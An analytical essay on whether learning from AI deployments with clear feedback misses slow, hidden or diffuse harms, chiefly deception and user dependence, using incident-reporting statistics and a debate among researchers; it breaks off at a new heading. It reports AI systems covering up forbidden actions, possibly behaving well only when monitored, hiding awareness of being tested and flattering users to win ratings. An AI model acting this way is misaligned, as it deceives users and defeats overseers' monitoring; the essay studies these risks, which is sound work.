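# Does learning from AI deployments with clear feedback miss the harms that are hard to see?

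## What deployments teach, and what makes a harm hard to see

AI developers test their systems before release, but tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. After release, users make millions of requests that nobody foresaw, and developers watch what goes wrong, fix it and release again. Much of what companies and regulators know about AI safety comes from this cycle. It works fastest when a failure is immediate and obvious, such as a program crash. It may work badly for harms that are slow, hidden or spread thinly across many people. The main examples are deception by AI systems and people's dependence on them.

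### Release, watch, correct

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls the cycle *iterative deployment* and explains its reasons in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect advanced AI to arrive in a single jump. On that view, there was little to practise with earlier systems except caution, so OpenAI at first held back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to study how the current one is used. OpenAI opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, and reported that over the next two years misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Developers can't write tests for misuse they haven't imagined, so this is probably the best argument for the cycle.

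OpenAI described how it tests and releases new versions of ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff run a new version through fixed sets of test questions, and in-house experts talk to it and judge how it feels. OpenAI then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings, which version they prefer and how they use it. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the version to everyone and monitors it. What OpenAI learns goes into the next round of tests and sometimes straight into training, where it has used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down as one of the signals that shape a model's behaviour. This cycle can be quick. One update to the GPT-4o model reached all users on a Friday in April 2025, OpenAI could see by Sunday that the model's behaviour was off, and it began withdrawing the update on Monday.

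Medicine may adopt the same practice. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) compares it to the routine quality control of imaging machines, and proposes that findings from use inform the requirements and training of the next version. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It found broad agreement that somebody must monitor AI systems in use, but no settled method for doing so.

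### The kinds of feedback

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates data on how people use a system from data on the harm it does. Usage data accumulate automatically, but harm data mostly depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it.

| Feedback | Who sees it first | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test or crash | The user; the developer too, if the user mentions it | Seconds to minutes |
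| Thumbs up or down | The developer | Seconds, for one answer at a time |
| Complaint | The developer's support staff, or the public on social media | Hours to days |
| Conversation logs | The developer alone | Whenever someone analyses them |
| Incident report | A regulator, or the editors of a public database | Days to months |
| Lawsuit | A court, then the press | Months or years |

Users complain only if they know something is wrong and bother to report it. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. Logs can record faults that nobody has complained about, but outsiders rarely get to read them.

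Some incident reports are required by law, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how narrow the requirements are. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with certain systems to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers, and only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches or loss of control. The public therefore relies on *incident databases*, collections of reported AI failures that editors draw mostly from news. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) puts the delay before an entry appears at days to months, compared with two to fifteen days for the mandatory European reports.

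Lawsuits are even slower, but they can reveal what no rating would. Several families have sued chatbot companies for wrongful death after a relative's suicide. The people who died had confided in the chatbots, often over thousands of messages.

### A wrong invoice and a lost friend

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that adds sales tax to an invoice, and the assistant's code rounds at the wrong step. She runs her tests, and within seconds one fails with a message showing the line and the figure that came out a cent too low. She pastes the message into the conversation, and the assistant fixes the function. The conversation log now contains the error, its cause and its correction, and the assistant's developer can count how many other conversations are similar.

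Real cases are messier but follow the same pattern. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and got one that deleted entire rows. The user ran it, lost the data and complained. The fault would have been hard to spot without the complaint.

Suppose a man who lives alone starts talking most evenings to a companion chatbot, a product that plays the part of a friend or partner. It is kind to him and he rates it highly. A year later he sees two friends a month instead of six. No message in the log is wrong. He may not have noticed the change, or he may put it down to a new job, and he could be right, because some people lose touch with friends in any year. To find out whether the chatbot contributed, the developer would need to know how often he saw friends before and how the social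 lives of similar people without a chatbot changed over the same year, but it has neither piece of information.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers have a duty to look for harms like this one. A user who reads his own conversations one exchange at a time can hardly notice a drift that takes months, while the developer can see it in the combined data of many users. That is about half right for the man in the example, because his logs show his evening conversations getting longer but not what happens with his friends, unless he mentions it.

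The coding assistant is a *legible deployment*, a use of AI in which failures show up quickly and clearly and can be traced. The man's loss is an *illegible harm*, one that ordinary feedback from use tends to miss. These labels don't fit whole industries, because a coding assistant can also write a program that passes every test but has a security hole that nobody finds for two years.

### Four ways to escape notice

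A *diffuse harm* is spread over many people or occasions, and each share is too small to report. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) describes a hypothetical writing assistant used by several teams in one organisation. Each text suits the team that asked for it. Only someone who compares texts across teams over time would notice the same narrative structure in unrelated work. If that sameness is harmful, no single team would have a reason to report it.

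A *delayed harm* appears long after the use that caused it. A nursing student who leaves her dosage calculations to an assistant may get good marks for two years, and her lack of skill may show only when she first has to do the calculations alone on a ward. By then, the version of the assistant she used is probably no longer in use. Rao and colleagues list long-term tracking among the barriers to monitoring because it requires extra logging and a long period of observation.

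A *hidden harm* is one that a person or the AI system itself conceals, or that the victim cannot perceive. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside the company's Claude models, mentions attempts by Claude and other systems to cover up forbidden actions. The job looks finished to a user who reads only the system's final message.

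A harm can also be obvious to its victim but *hard to attribute*. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. Each applicant knows that the lender refused them, but cannot tell whether a model, a rule or a clerk was responsible, and does not have the money to find out. The lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern. The case has dropped out of the *reporting chain*, the steps that lead from a harm to a public record.

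A harm can be hard to see in more than one of these ways. The lonely man's loss is delayed and hard to attribute, and it is also diffuse if a million users each see one fewer friend.

### Why deception and dependence differ

*Deception* here means that an AI system produces false beliefs in people in a way that serves a goal it has acquired or that training pushed it toward. The system itself conceals the harm, so watching more closely may not help. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that a model could cooperate when monitored and pursue other ends when detection is unlikely. If so, a clean record under monitoring is weak evidence of how the model behaves the rest of the time.

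*Dependence* is emotional or practical reliance on an AI system that persists while it weakens the user's relationships, skill or judgement. Nobody has to conceal it, and the user often welcomes it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The tool rated this potential as severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The ratings measure risk, not actual harm. Privacy limits also confined the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow users over months, as a study of dependence would need to.

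Deception gives no warning signal, but dependence gives a misleading one, because the user is pleased and keeps coming back, which a company that makes its money from attention will count as success. *Sycophancy*, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, makes this worse. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* describes how validation can build up over a long acquaintance without the friction of human company.

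Dependence is also harder to judge than a failed software test, because people disagree about when it is a harm. Some reliance is just the use of a good tool. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation has lost a skill without losing any power over their life.

### Two meanings of "legible"

In November 2025 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, used the word "legible" differently. He calls a problem legible when researchers, funders, company leaders and policymakers can understand it. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists some that may still need explaining to them, including the manipulation of humans by AI, intentional or not, and the chance that AI-granted power corrupts the people who receive it. Dai's argument about research priorities rests on this sense of the word, but the question of skewed learning concerns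 the other sense, clear feedback from use.

A harm can be legible in one sense but not another. Any legislator can understand the harm when a chatbot draws a lonely man away from his friends, but deployment gives almost no feedback on it. The reverse also happens. Lindsey notes OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less *monitorable* than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that someone who reads it is less likely to catch misbehaviour. Engineers can measure this and compare models, but it is harder to get a parliament to see why it matters.

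How clear the feedback is also depends on the tools used to read it. Sheahan had AI models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and look for a fault in the assistant's behaviour that might explain it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users seemed unable to notice some of the faults themselves. OpenAI's o1 model, then about a year old, was not capable enough for the work, and GPT-5 did it better, so a class of failures became possible to find within roughly a year. But because the search starts from users whose mood got worse, it would probably never find the contented man with the companion chatbot.

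Other tools examine a model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that turns this activity from long lists of numbers into readable sentences. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

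Harms can also become harder to see. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so anyone who relies on reading what a model writes may come to catch fewer harms.

### Three claims, one worry

People who worry about learning from clear feedback tend to treat three claims as one. The mildest is that the record of known AI failures is skewed toward those that are easy to observe. There is good reason to believe this, though the size of the skew is a separate question. Mengesha and colleagues judge that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones.

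A stronger claim, that the skew leaves the field ignorant, does not follow from the mild one. Epidemiologists routinely work from incomplete records, and researchers can look for what the record lacks, as Sharma and Sheahan both did in conversation logs. The field would be ignorant only if such efforts were missing, were too weak, or had no influence on what people believe.

The last claim is that the gap exists *because* developers and researchers favour domains where feedback is clear. Some evidence fits this claim. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, 2025). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole models and now measures its progress by empirical feedback. Participants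 in the workshops on monitoring named the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data are easy to get.

But there are rival explanations. Privacy limits kept Sharma's team to single transcripts, and would have done so even if Anthropic had cared only about dependence. Long follow-ups are expensive, and companies have little to gain from publishing their own incidents. If causes like these are the main ones, a developer could stop favouring coding and still know nothing about the man's friends.

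## How selective observation distorts what is learned

A skewed record of AI failures might be only slightly wrong, or it might make the most common harm look like the rarest. A short calculation shows that a small skew can reverse the true ranking of harms by frequency.

### From cases to records

Let $h$ be the number of cases of some harm, and let $d$ be its *recording probability*, the chance that any one case reaches the public record. The record should then contain about $h \times d$ cases of that harm. With several harms, the share of the record that belongs to harm $i$ is

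$$\text{share}_i = \frac{h_i d_i}{\sum_j h_j d_j}$$

The shares match reality only if $d$ is the same for every harm. It probably isn't, because a case has to pass every step of the reporting chain. In Mengesha and colleagues' version, someone must be able to detect the harm (detection), recognise it as an AI failure (attribution) and make a record that survives (recording). The record must then reach a person who reports it (disclosure), and a database must pick up the report (capture). The example below leaves out their sixth step, whether the report fits the database's definitions. If each step's probability counts only the cases that passed the previous step, $d$ is the product of the five probabilities.

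Mengesha and colleagues write that biases along the chain "compound multiplicatively", but they give no numbers for the steps. In an example with invented numbers, a coding assistant deletes the files of 1,000 people, and a companion chatbot causes 20,000 people to lose a friendship each.

| | Deleted files | Lost friendships |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Attribution | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 0.1 |
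| Disclosure | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recording probability | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Cases | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected records | 90 | 2 |

Twenty friendships are lost for every deletion, but the record contains 45 deletions for every lost friendship. Someone who knew only the record would think lost friendships made up 2% of these harms, when they make up 95%.

A gap like this can arise without an extreme obstacle at any one step. A harm that is half as likely as another to get through each of the five steps is 32 times less likely to be recorded. The gap is also hard to close by improving only the end of the chain. A database that caught every report instead of half of them would contain 180 deletions and 4 lost friendships, which is still 45 to 1. Even if people detected and attributed lost friendships as reliably as deletions, the original database would contain 72 lost friendships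 and 90 deletions, although lost friendships are 20 times as common.

The same distortion occurs within a single kind of harm, because severe cases are easier to notice than mild ones. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) explain in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* that health authorities mostly hear about patients who are ill enough to seek care, so a disease looks deadlier than it is. A record of harms from companion chatbots would likewise include the user who died but almost none of the users who stopped calling a friend, so harm would look rarer than it is and the typical case would look worse. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, says dependence and subtle persuasion are likely to be under-counted because they rarely produce a single event that anyone could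 report.

Patterns in a record can also be false. Lipsitch and colleagues describe how this happens when cases can enter a database by either of two routes. For example, suppose newspapers cover a chatbot tragedy if the victim was a teenager or if the transcript is shocking. Half of all victims are teenagers, half of all transcripts are shocking, and the two are unrelated. Every reported adult case then has a shocking transcript, because newspapers left out the other adult cases, but only half of the reported teenage cases do. A reader would wrongly conclude that chatbots say worse things to adults. According to Lipsitch and colleagues, nobody can work out the size of such an error without knowing how the cases got into the data.

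### Harm that has not appeared yet

Delay shrinks the record further. Say that use of a product grows at a steady rate $g$ and that harm appears $L$ years after the use that caused it. The harm visible today then comes only from use that is at least $L$ years old. Because use has been growing, this older use is a small part of the total. Of all the cases that use up to now will eventually cause, the share already visible is

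$$e^{-gL}$$

If use triples every year, $g$ is about 1.1, and with a two-year delay the visible share is one ninth. Tripling is a realistic rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in which people in the US sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025.

Epidemiologists use the same calculation early in an outbreak, when many of the patients who will die haven't died yet. In an example from Lipsitch and colleagues, cases double every two weeks and deaths are reported three weeks after cases. The estimated death rate is then too low by a factor of $2^{3/2}$, or about 2.8.

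A fixed delay is a simplification. Some users might lose a friend within months and others after five years, and the early cases make the harm visible sooner. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean $L$, the visible share is $1/(1+gL)$, which is 31% in the example instead of 11%. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* applied a correction of this kind to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. Using data from the first few weeks, it estimated the death rate among confirmed cases at 18.1%, with a range of 10.5% to 28.1%. By the end of the outbreak, 17.2% had died.

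So anyone who knows both the growth rate and the usual delay can correct for the delay. A chatbot company knows how fast its use is growing but probably has little idea how long a friendship takes to lapse. It could also misread the later figures. After use levels off, reports keep rising for about two years because harm from the years of growth is still appearing, so the product seems to be getting worse even though it hasn't changed.

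### What an empty record is worth

With a two-year delay, only a ninth of the 20,000 lost friendships would have happened by now. The expected number of records would fall from 2 to about 0.2, so there would most likely be none.

If reports arrive independently, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number. This chance is 0.135 for 2 expected reports and 0.82 for 0.2. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chatbot causes 20,000 lost friendships or none, and then finds no reports. If the harm would have produced 2 reports on average, she should lower her estimate that it exists from 50% to 12%. If it would have produced 0.2, she has learned almost nothing and should lower her estimate only to 45%.

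An empty record also rules out less harm when a smaller share of cases is reported. When 3 reports are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%, a common standard for ruling something out. It takes 33 cases of deleted files to produce 3 expected reports, compared with 30,000 lost friendships, even if those are reported without delay. An empty record would therefore be good evidence that the coding assistant rarely deletes files, but it would not rule out that the chatbot has led tens of thousands of people to lose a friend.

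Real reports don't arrive independently. One lawsuit in the news leads other families to come forward, so reports cluster, and long gaps between reports are more common than the formula implies for the same average. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts. This mistake is most dangerous with deception, because if an AI system conceals its failures well enough, the expected number of reports stays near zero however many failures there are.

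### Why more of the same data does not help

Whether collecting more reports helps depends on why cases are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin set out the conditions under which an analyst can ignore whatever made data go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introduction to the categories that grew out of this work, illustrates them with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out, the lost measurements are a random selection and the rest are still representative. If it fails more often on soft surfaces, an analyst who knows the surface for each weighing can correct for that. But if it fails more often with heavy objects, the data are *missing not at random*, meaning the chance that a measurement is missing depends on the weight it would have recorded.

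A company's complaints system can fail in the same ways. A server that crashes occasionally loses all kinds of complaints at about the same rate. If the company loses more complaints in Portuguese than in English, it can give the remaining Portuguese ones more weight. But if the people who depend most on a chatbot are the least inclined to complain about it, weighting by language, age or country won't help much, because they will still complain less than other users of the same age in the same country.

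The record can't show which of these situations produced it. In the invented example, the record of 90 deletions and 2 lost friendships would be the same if both harms had a recording probability of 0.09 and only 22 people had lost a friend because of the chatbot. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For any model in which data are missing not at random, another model in which they are missing at random fits the observed data exactly as well. The two make different predictions about the missing values, and choosing between them requires either information from outside the data or an assumption.

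A longer record doesn't help either. Twice as many years of reports would give 180 deletions and 4 lost friendships, the same ratio with a smaller margin of error. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which comes from observing only a sample, from problems that "persist when sample size grows without bound". *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) explains that when data are missing, even endless sampling would recover only the distribution of what gets observed.

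Opinion polls show how expensive a small bias can be, because an election later reveals the right answer. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the error of a sample average:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and the thing measured, $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is how much people differ on the thing measured. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) applied the formula to a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The correlation between answering the survey and voting for Donald Trump averaged only −0.0044 across the states. In Texas, the survey reached 4,222 people and 11.4 million voted, so the square root in the formula is about 52. With a correlation of −0.0044, the estimate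 of Trump's share there would be about 11 percentage points too low.

Chooi also calculated how large a truly random sample would have to be to match the survey's accuracy. It was 19 people for Texas and 17 for Wyoming, where the survey had only 88 respondents. The extra 4,000 or so respondents in Texas made the estimate hardly any more accurate, but they narrowed the margin of error around a wrong number.

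A much larger survey had the same problem. During the Covid-19 pandemic, about 250,000 American Facebook users a week answered questions about their health. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) compared the answers with official vaccination figures. The survey typically overestimated the vaccination rate by 13 percentage points, making it no more accurate than a random sample of about 15 people. User ratings of chatbots also come from people who chose to respond, so there is no reason to expect even a million ratings to avoid this error.

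### When developers act on the record

A skewed record misleads the people who read it and also affects what gets fixed, because developers use it to decide what to work on. We have to work out the effects from invented numbers, but the logic is simple.

A hypothetical product has 100 faults that users notice and 100 that stay hidden from them. In each round of release and repair, the developer finds and fixes 90% of the remaining noticeable faults and 1% of the remaining hidden ones. After two rounds, 1 noticeable fault and 98 hidden ones are left. The developer found 91 faults in the first round and will find about 2 in the third, although the product still has half of its original faults. Users are better off after the repairs. But if the developer takes the falling count as a sign that the product is safe overall and lets use triple, the remaining hidden faults will do almost three times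 as much harm as the hidden faults did at the start.

In this example, fixing a noticeable fault never fixes a hidden one, which is too pessimistic. If careless training makes a coding assistant both delete files and leave security holes, better training may fix both. How much fixing visible faults also reduces hidden ones depends largely on how often they share a cause, which is an empirical question.

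When a developer trains a system directly on a visible measure, such as complaints, hidden faults can increase. Complaints stop when a fault is fixed, but they also stop when it becomes harder to notice. Of 100 changes that each end one complaint, perhaps 80 fix the fault and 20 make the assistant present broken work more convincingly. A developer who sees only the complaints can't tell the two kinds of change apart and keeps all 100. There are then 100 fewer visible faults but 20 more hidden ones.

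More generally, a developer chooses among candidate versions by a measured score $V$, such as average user rating, while each version also does some unmeasured harm $H$. If the relation between them is roughly linear, each point gained in $V$ changes $H$ on average by

$$\beta = \frac{\text{cov}(V,H)}{\text{var}(V)}$$

If versions with better scores also tend to do less hidden harm, $\beta$ is negative, and selecting those versions reduces harm the developer never measured. This is probably the usual case for code, where a version that passes more tests tends to have fewer undiscovered bugs. If whatever raises the score also raises the hidden harm, $\beta$ is positive, and every round of selection adds more.

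For companion chatbots, $\beta$ could well be positive, because the warmth that earns a high rating may also make a user's friends seem less necessary. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues examined also suggest a positive $\beta$, but they compared conversations rather than versions of a model, so their result doesn't show what training on ratings would do. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is more direct evidence about training. But because OpenAI saw the problem within days, the update is evidence that short-term feedback can misdirect training and only weak evidence that the resulting harm stays hidden.

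Acting on the record can also make the next record more skewed, because developers build alarms for failures they already know about. If an alarm ensured that every file deletion was detected and attributed, the invented record would contain 125 deletions instead of 90, but still 2 lost friendships. The ratio would rise from 45 to 1 to about 62 to 1, even though both harms were as common as before.

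### Bias is not ignorance

Even a badly skewed record can be useful if the size of its bias is known, because analysts can then subtract the bias. Chooi corrected the 2024 poll estimates without using the 2024 result, by combining the 2016 turnout with the correlation between answering the survey and voting for Trump in its 2016 edition. This reduced the typical error in Trump's share across the states from 13 points to 5.

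The correction worked because the bias had hardly changed in eight years, and Chooi could measure that bias only because there had been an election in 2016. There is no official count of friendships lost to chatbots, so a similar correction would first require studies that don't depend on reports to measure the harm properly in at least one group of people.

A bias of unknown size does little damage to estimates of a trend, as long as it stays constant. If there are $h_1$ cases in one year and $h_2$ in the next, and $d$ is the same in both, the ratio of the records is $h_2 d / h_1 d$. The $d$ cancels, and the record gives the right trend. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who were on the team that ran the Facebook survey, defended it on these grounds in *Big data, big problems*. They pointed out that the survey was meant to give early warning of rising infections, which it could do as long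 as its biases changed slowly or not at all. Yang and colleagues later tested the idea on vaccination figures. For the change from one week to the next, the American survey was as good as a random sample of about 10,000 people, compared with 15 for the overall level. A sample of 10,000 is still only about 4% of the number who answered, but it is large enough to be useful.

Mengesha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to chatbots. Of the conversations about suicide and self-harm described earlier, they estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of such conversations tripled, so the share with these responses fell from about 60% to a third. Someone who saw only the totals would think chatbots had become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in the estimate, which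 extrapolates from OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots. They give a 59% weight to harm per conversation having fallen while use grew, 10% to it having risen, and the remaining 31% to the data being unable to settle the matter. Despite this uncertainty, the estimate provides some evidence about a harm that seldom enters incident databases.

The biases of incident databases may not be stable over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers could price AI risks, notes that people submit more reports to the AI Incident Database when AI is in the news. It predicts that under-reporting will grow as AI becomes routine and single failures attract less coverage. If the number of cases doubles while the chance of each being recorded halves, the number of recorded cases stays the same. Deception is worse still, because a system that gets better at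 concealing its failures makes them less likely to be recorded, so recorded failures could fall even as actual failures increase.

### How large is the recording probability?

The recording probabilities in the example were chosen to reverse the true order of the two harms, and different probabilities could preserve it. If lost friendships had a probability of 0.5 at every step, the record would contain 625 of them and only 90 deletions. It would still understate the share of lost friendships, but it would correctly show that they were more common. The record reverses the order of two harms only when their recording probabilities differ by a larger factor than their numbers of cases do. In the example, the numbers of cases differ by a factor of 20 and the recording probabilities by a factor of 900. Nobody can tell from the formula which real harms meet this condition.

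The formula also counts every case equally. If each of the 1,000 acute cases were a death, many people would want a regulator to address them before the 20,000 lost friendships. The more urgent harm would then rank first in the record, but only by chance, because the reporting chain doesn't account for how serious each harm is.

Without outside information, reports establish little more than a minimum number of cases. Two genuine reports, for example, mean at least two cases. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, note that the range of possible true rates widens as the unreported share grows, and there are methods for narrowing it. Until someone applies them to a particular harm, selective observation is a reason to distrust an absence of reports, but it is not evidence that the harm exists, since a chatbot that had never caused anyone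 to lose a friend would also have no reports of it.

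## The dispute over whether to start where feedback is clear

A developer that knows its record of failures is skewed still has to choose what to study next. It can keep working on failures that show quickly, such as broken code, and hope that what it learns carries over to other failures. Or it can start studying deception and dependence now, though it may not be able to tell whether it is making progress. Researchers disagree about which is better, and much of the disagreement is about how people learn, how AI systems generalise and how company leaders behave.

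### When experience makes people better judges

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting experts' mistakes, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose quick decisions usually turned out well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found few. They agree that experience produces skill under two conditions. The environment must be *valid*, meaning that the available cues have a stable relation to what happens next, and people must have enough chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

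Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect babies with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases and found a set of signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature. By contrast, the experts whose long-term political forecasts Philip Tetlock collected did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

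Like the nurses, a programmer using a coding assistant gets clear feedback. A developer trying to find out whether its companion chatbot causes people to lose friends gets hardly any, so it may learn nothing from years of experience. The basic case for starting where feedback is clear is that researchers there can find out when they are wrong.

Quick feedback isn't enough, though. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they learned. An environment is *kind* if the two match closely and *wicked* if they don't. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often seemed to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his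 predictions came true because he was infecting them.

User ratings of a companion chatbot are probably wicked in this sense, because a user rates one answer within seconds and the developer applies what it learns from those ratings to a relationship that may last for years.

Skill also tends to be narrower than people assume. Kahneman and Klein note that auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman worries most about professionals such as psychotherapists, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements and become too confident about their long-term ones. Klein has seen less of this overconfidence in weather forecasters and engineers, who typically refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because their errors have direct consequences for them. An AI developer could resemble either group. It hears within days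 about an update that annoys people, but faces no direct consequence when a user loses a friendship, so it is probably closer to the psychotherapists when judging whether users are becoming dependent on its AI.

The two conditions are for good *intuition*, which limits what this research can support. Researchers can also use statistics, which help most where intuition does badly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgement with formal rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. So the psychology gives us good reason to distrust a developer's hunches about dependence, but little reason to put off measuring it.

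### Learning through gradual adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions already tend to learn in a sensible order, requiring a system to work well where mistakes do little harm before trusting it with important decisions. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, as electricity did. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, they expect its owners to shut it down and redesign it.

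Self-driving cars are a real-world example of a feedback loop between deployment and technology. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, went through the same kind of loop in hours. Cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the last.

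Real use can also reveal failures that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it had been using doctors' own suspicion of sepsis to predict it. People could count the missed patients because sepsis soon becomes obvious.

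Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. When a car fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harms from social media are so hard to attribute that researchers still disagree about them, and the companies arguably neglected safety. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence early because of the uses that resemble social media, and so they concede most of the argument about dependence.

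Gradual adoption also depends on somebody deciding what to adopt. A hospital can refuse a sepsis tool, but many suicidal people use general chatbots for support even though no institution approved them for that purpose.

Deception is a harder case for this view, because a system that behaves well until the stakes are high would pass every low-stakes trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an important engineering problem. They point out that testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch deception, and that existing controls, such as financial checks, would limit the damage. They may be right, but their answer depends on those defences working, and the low-stakes trials contribute little to it.

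### Whether the lessons carry over

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped develop *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people judge a system's answers and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer. As Dai restates Christiano's position, solving a problem that is hard to explain to decision-makers may require solving an easier one first. For example, researchers may need to learn how to align today's models before they can learn how to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer check. RLHF would then be worth developing even if it solved only the easier problem. Dai replies that supervision may not be the most neglected problem either, and that people could work on still more obscure ones.

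Christiano doubts that AI systems themselves will carry lessons from quick tasks to slow ones in the way people want. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth quotes Christiano's example of a voter called Bob. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but not how to help him work out whether he *should* vote for her.

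Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has argued against Christiano's view. He expects that developers will train systems on tasks with quick results, and that the systems will learn general reasoning and a general habit of following instructions. Both could then transfer to tasks that take years. People do something similar when they enter a new field, learn its ideas from verbal instructions and pursue goals that nobody has reduced to a score.

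Ngo also distinguishes the measurements used to train a system from those used to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Training requires very many judgements, so each has to be cheap. Release and withdrawal decisions need far fewer, so those judgements can be more careful and cover longer periods. Another participant in the exchange suggested that each could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Because the system never trains on these expensive measurements, Ngo thinks it is unlikely to learn to game them.

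Christiano expects the two kinds of measurement to converge, because developers will look for training methods that do well on the expensive one, which then becomes a target too. Both also measure how things look to people, and a system could as easily learn to earn high ratings as to do what people meant. He would not be surprised if a system behaved well for a year and failed later.

OpenAI's practice, at least with the withdrawn GPT-4o update, fits Christiano's side better, because the company used people's ratings both to train the model and to check it before release. Based on Ngo's distinction, one remedy would be for a company to train a companion chatbot on daily ratings but decide whether to keep it on the market using a year-long study that counted its users' friends. The two measurements would be different enough for one to check the other.

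### Problems that iteration never meets

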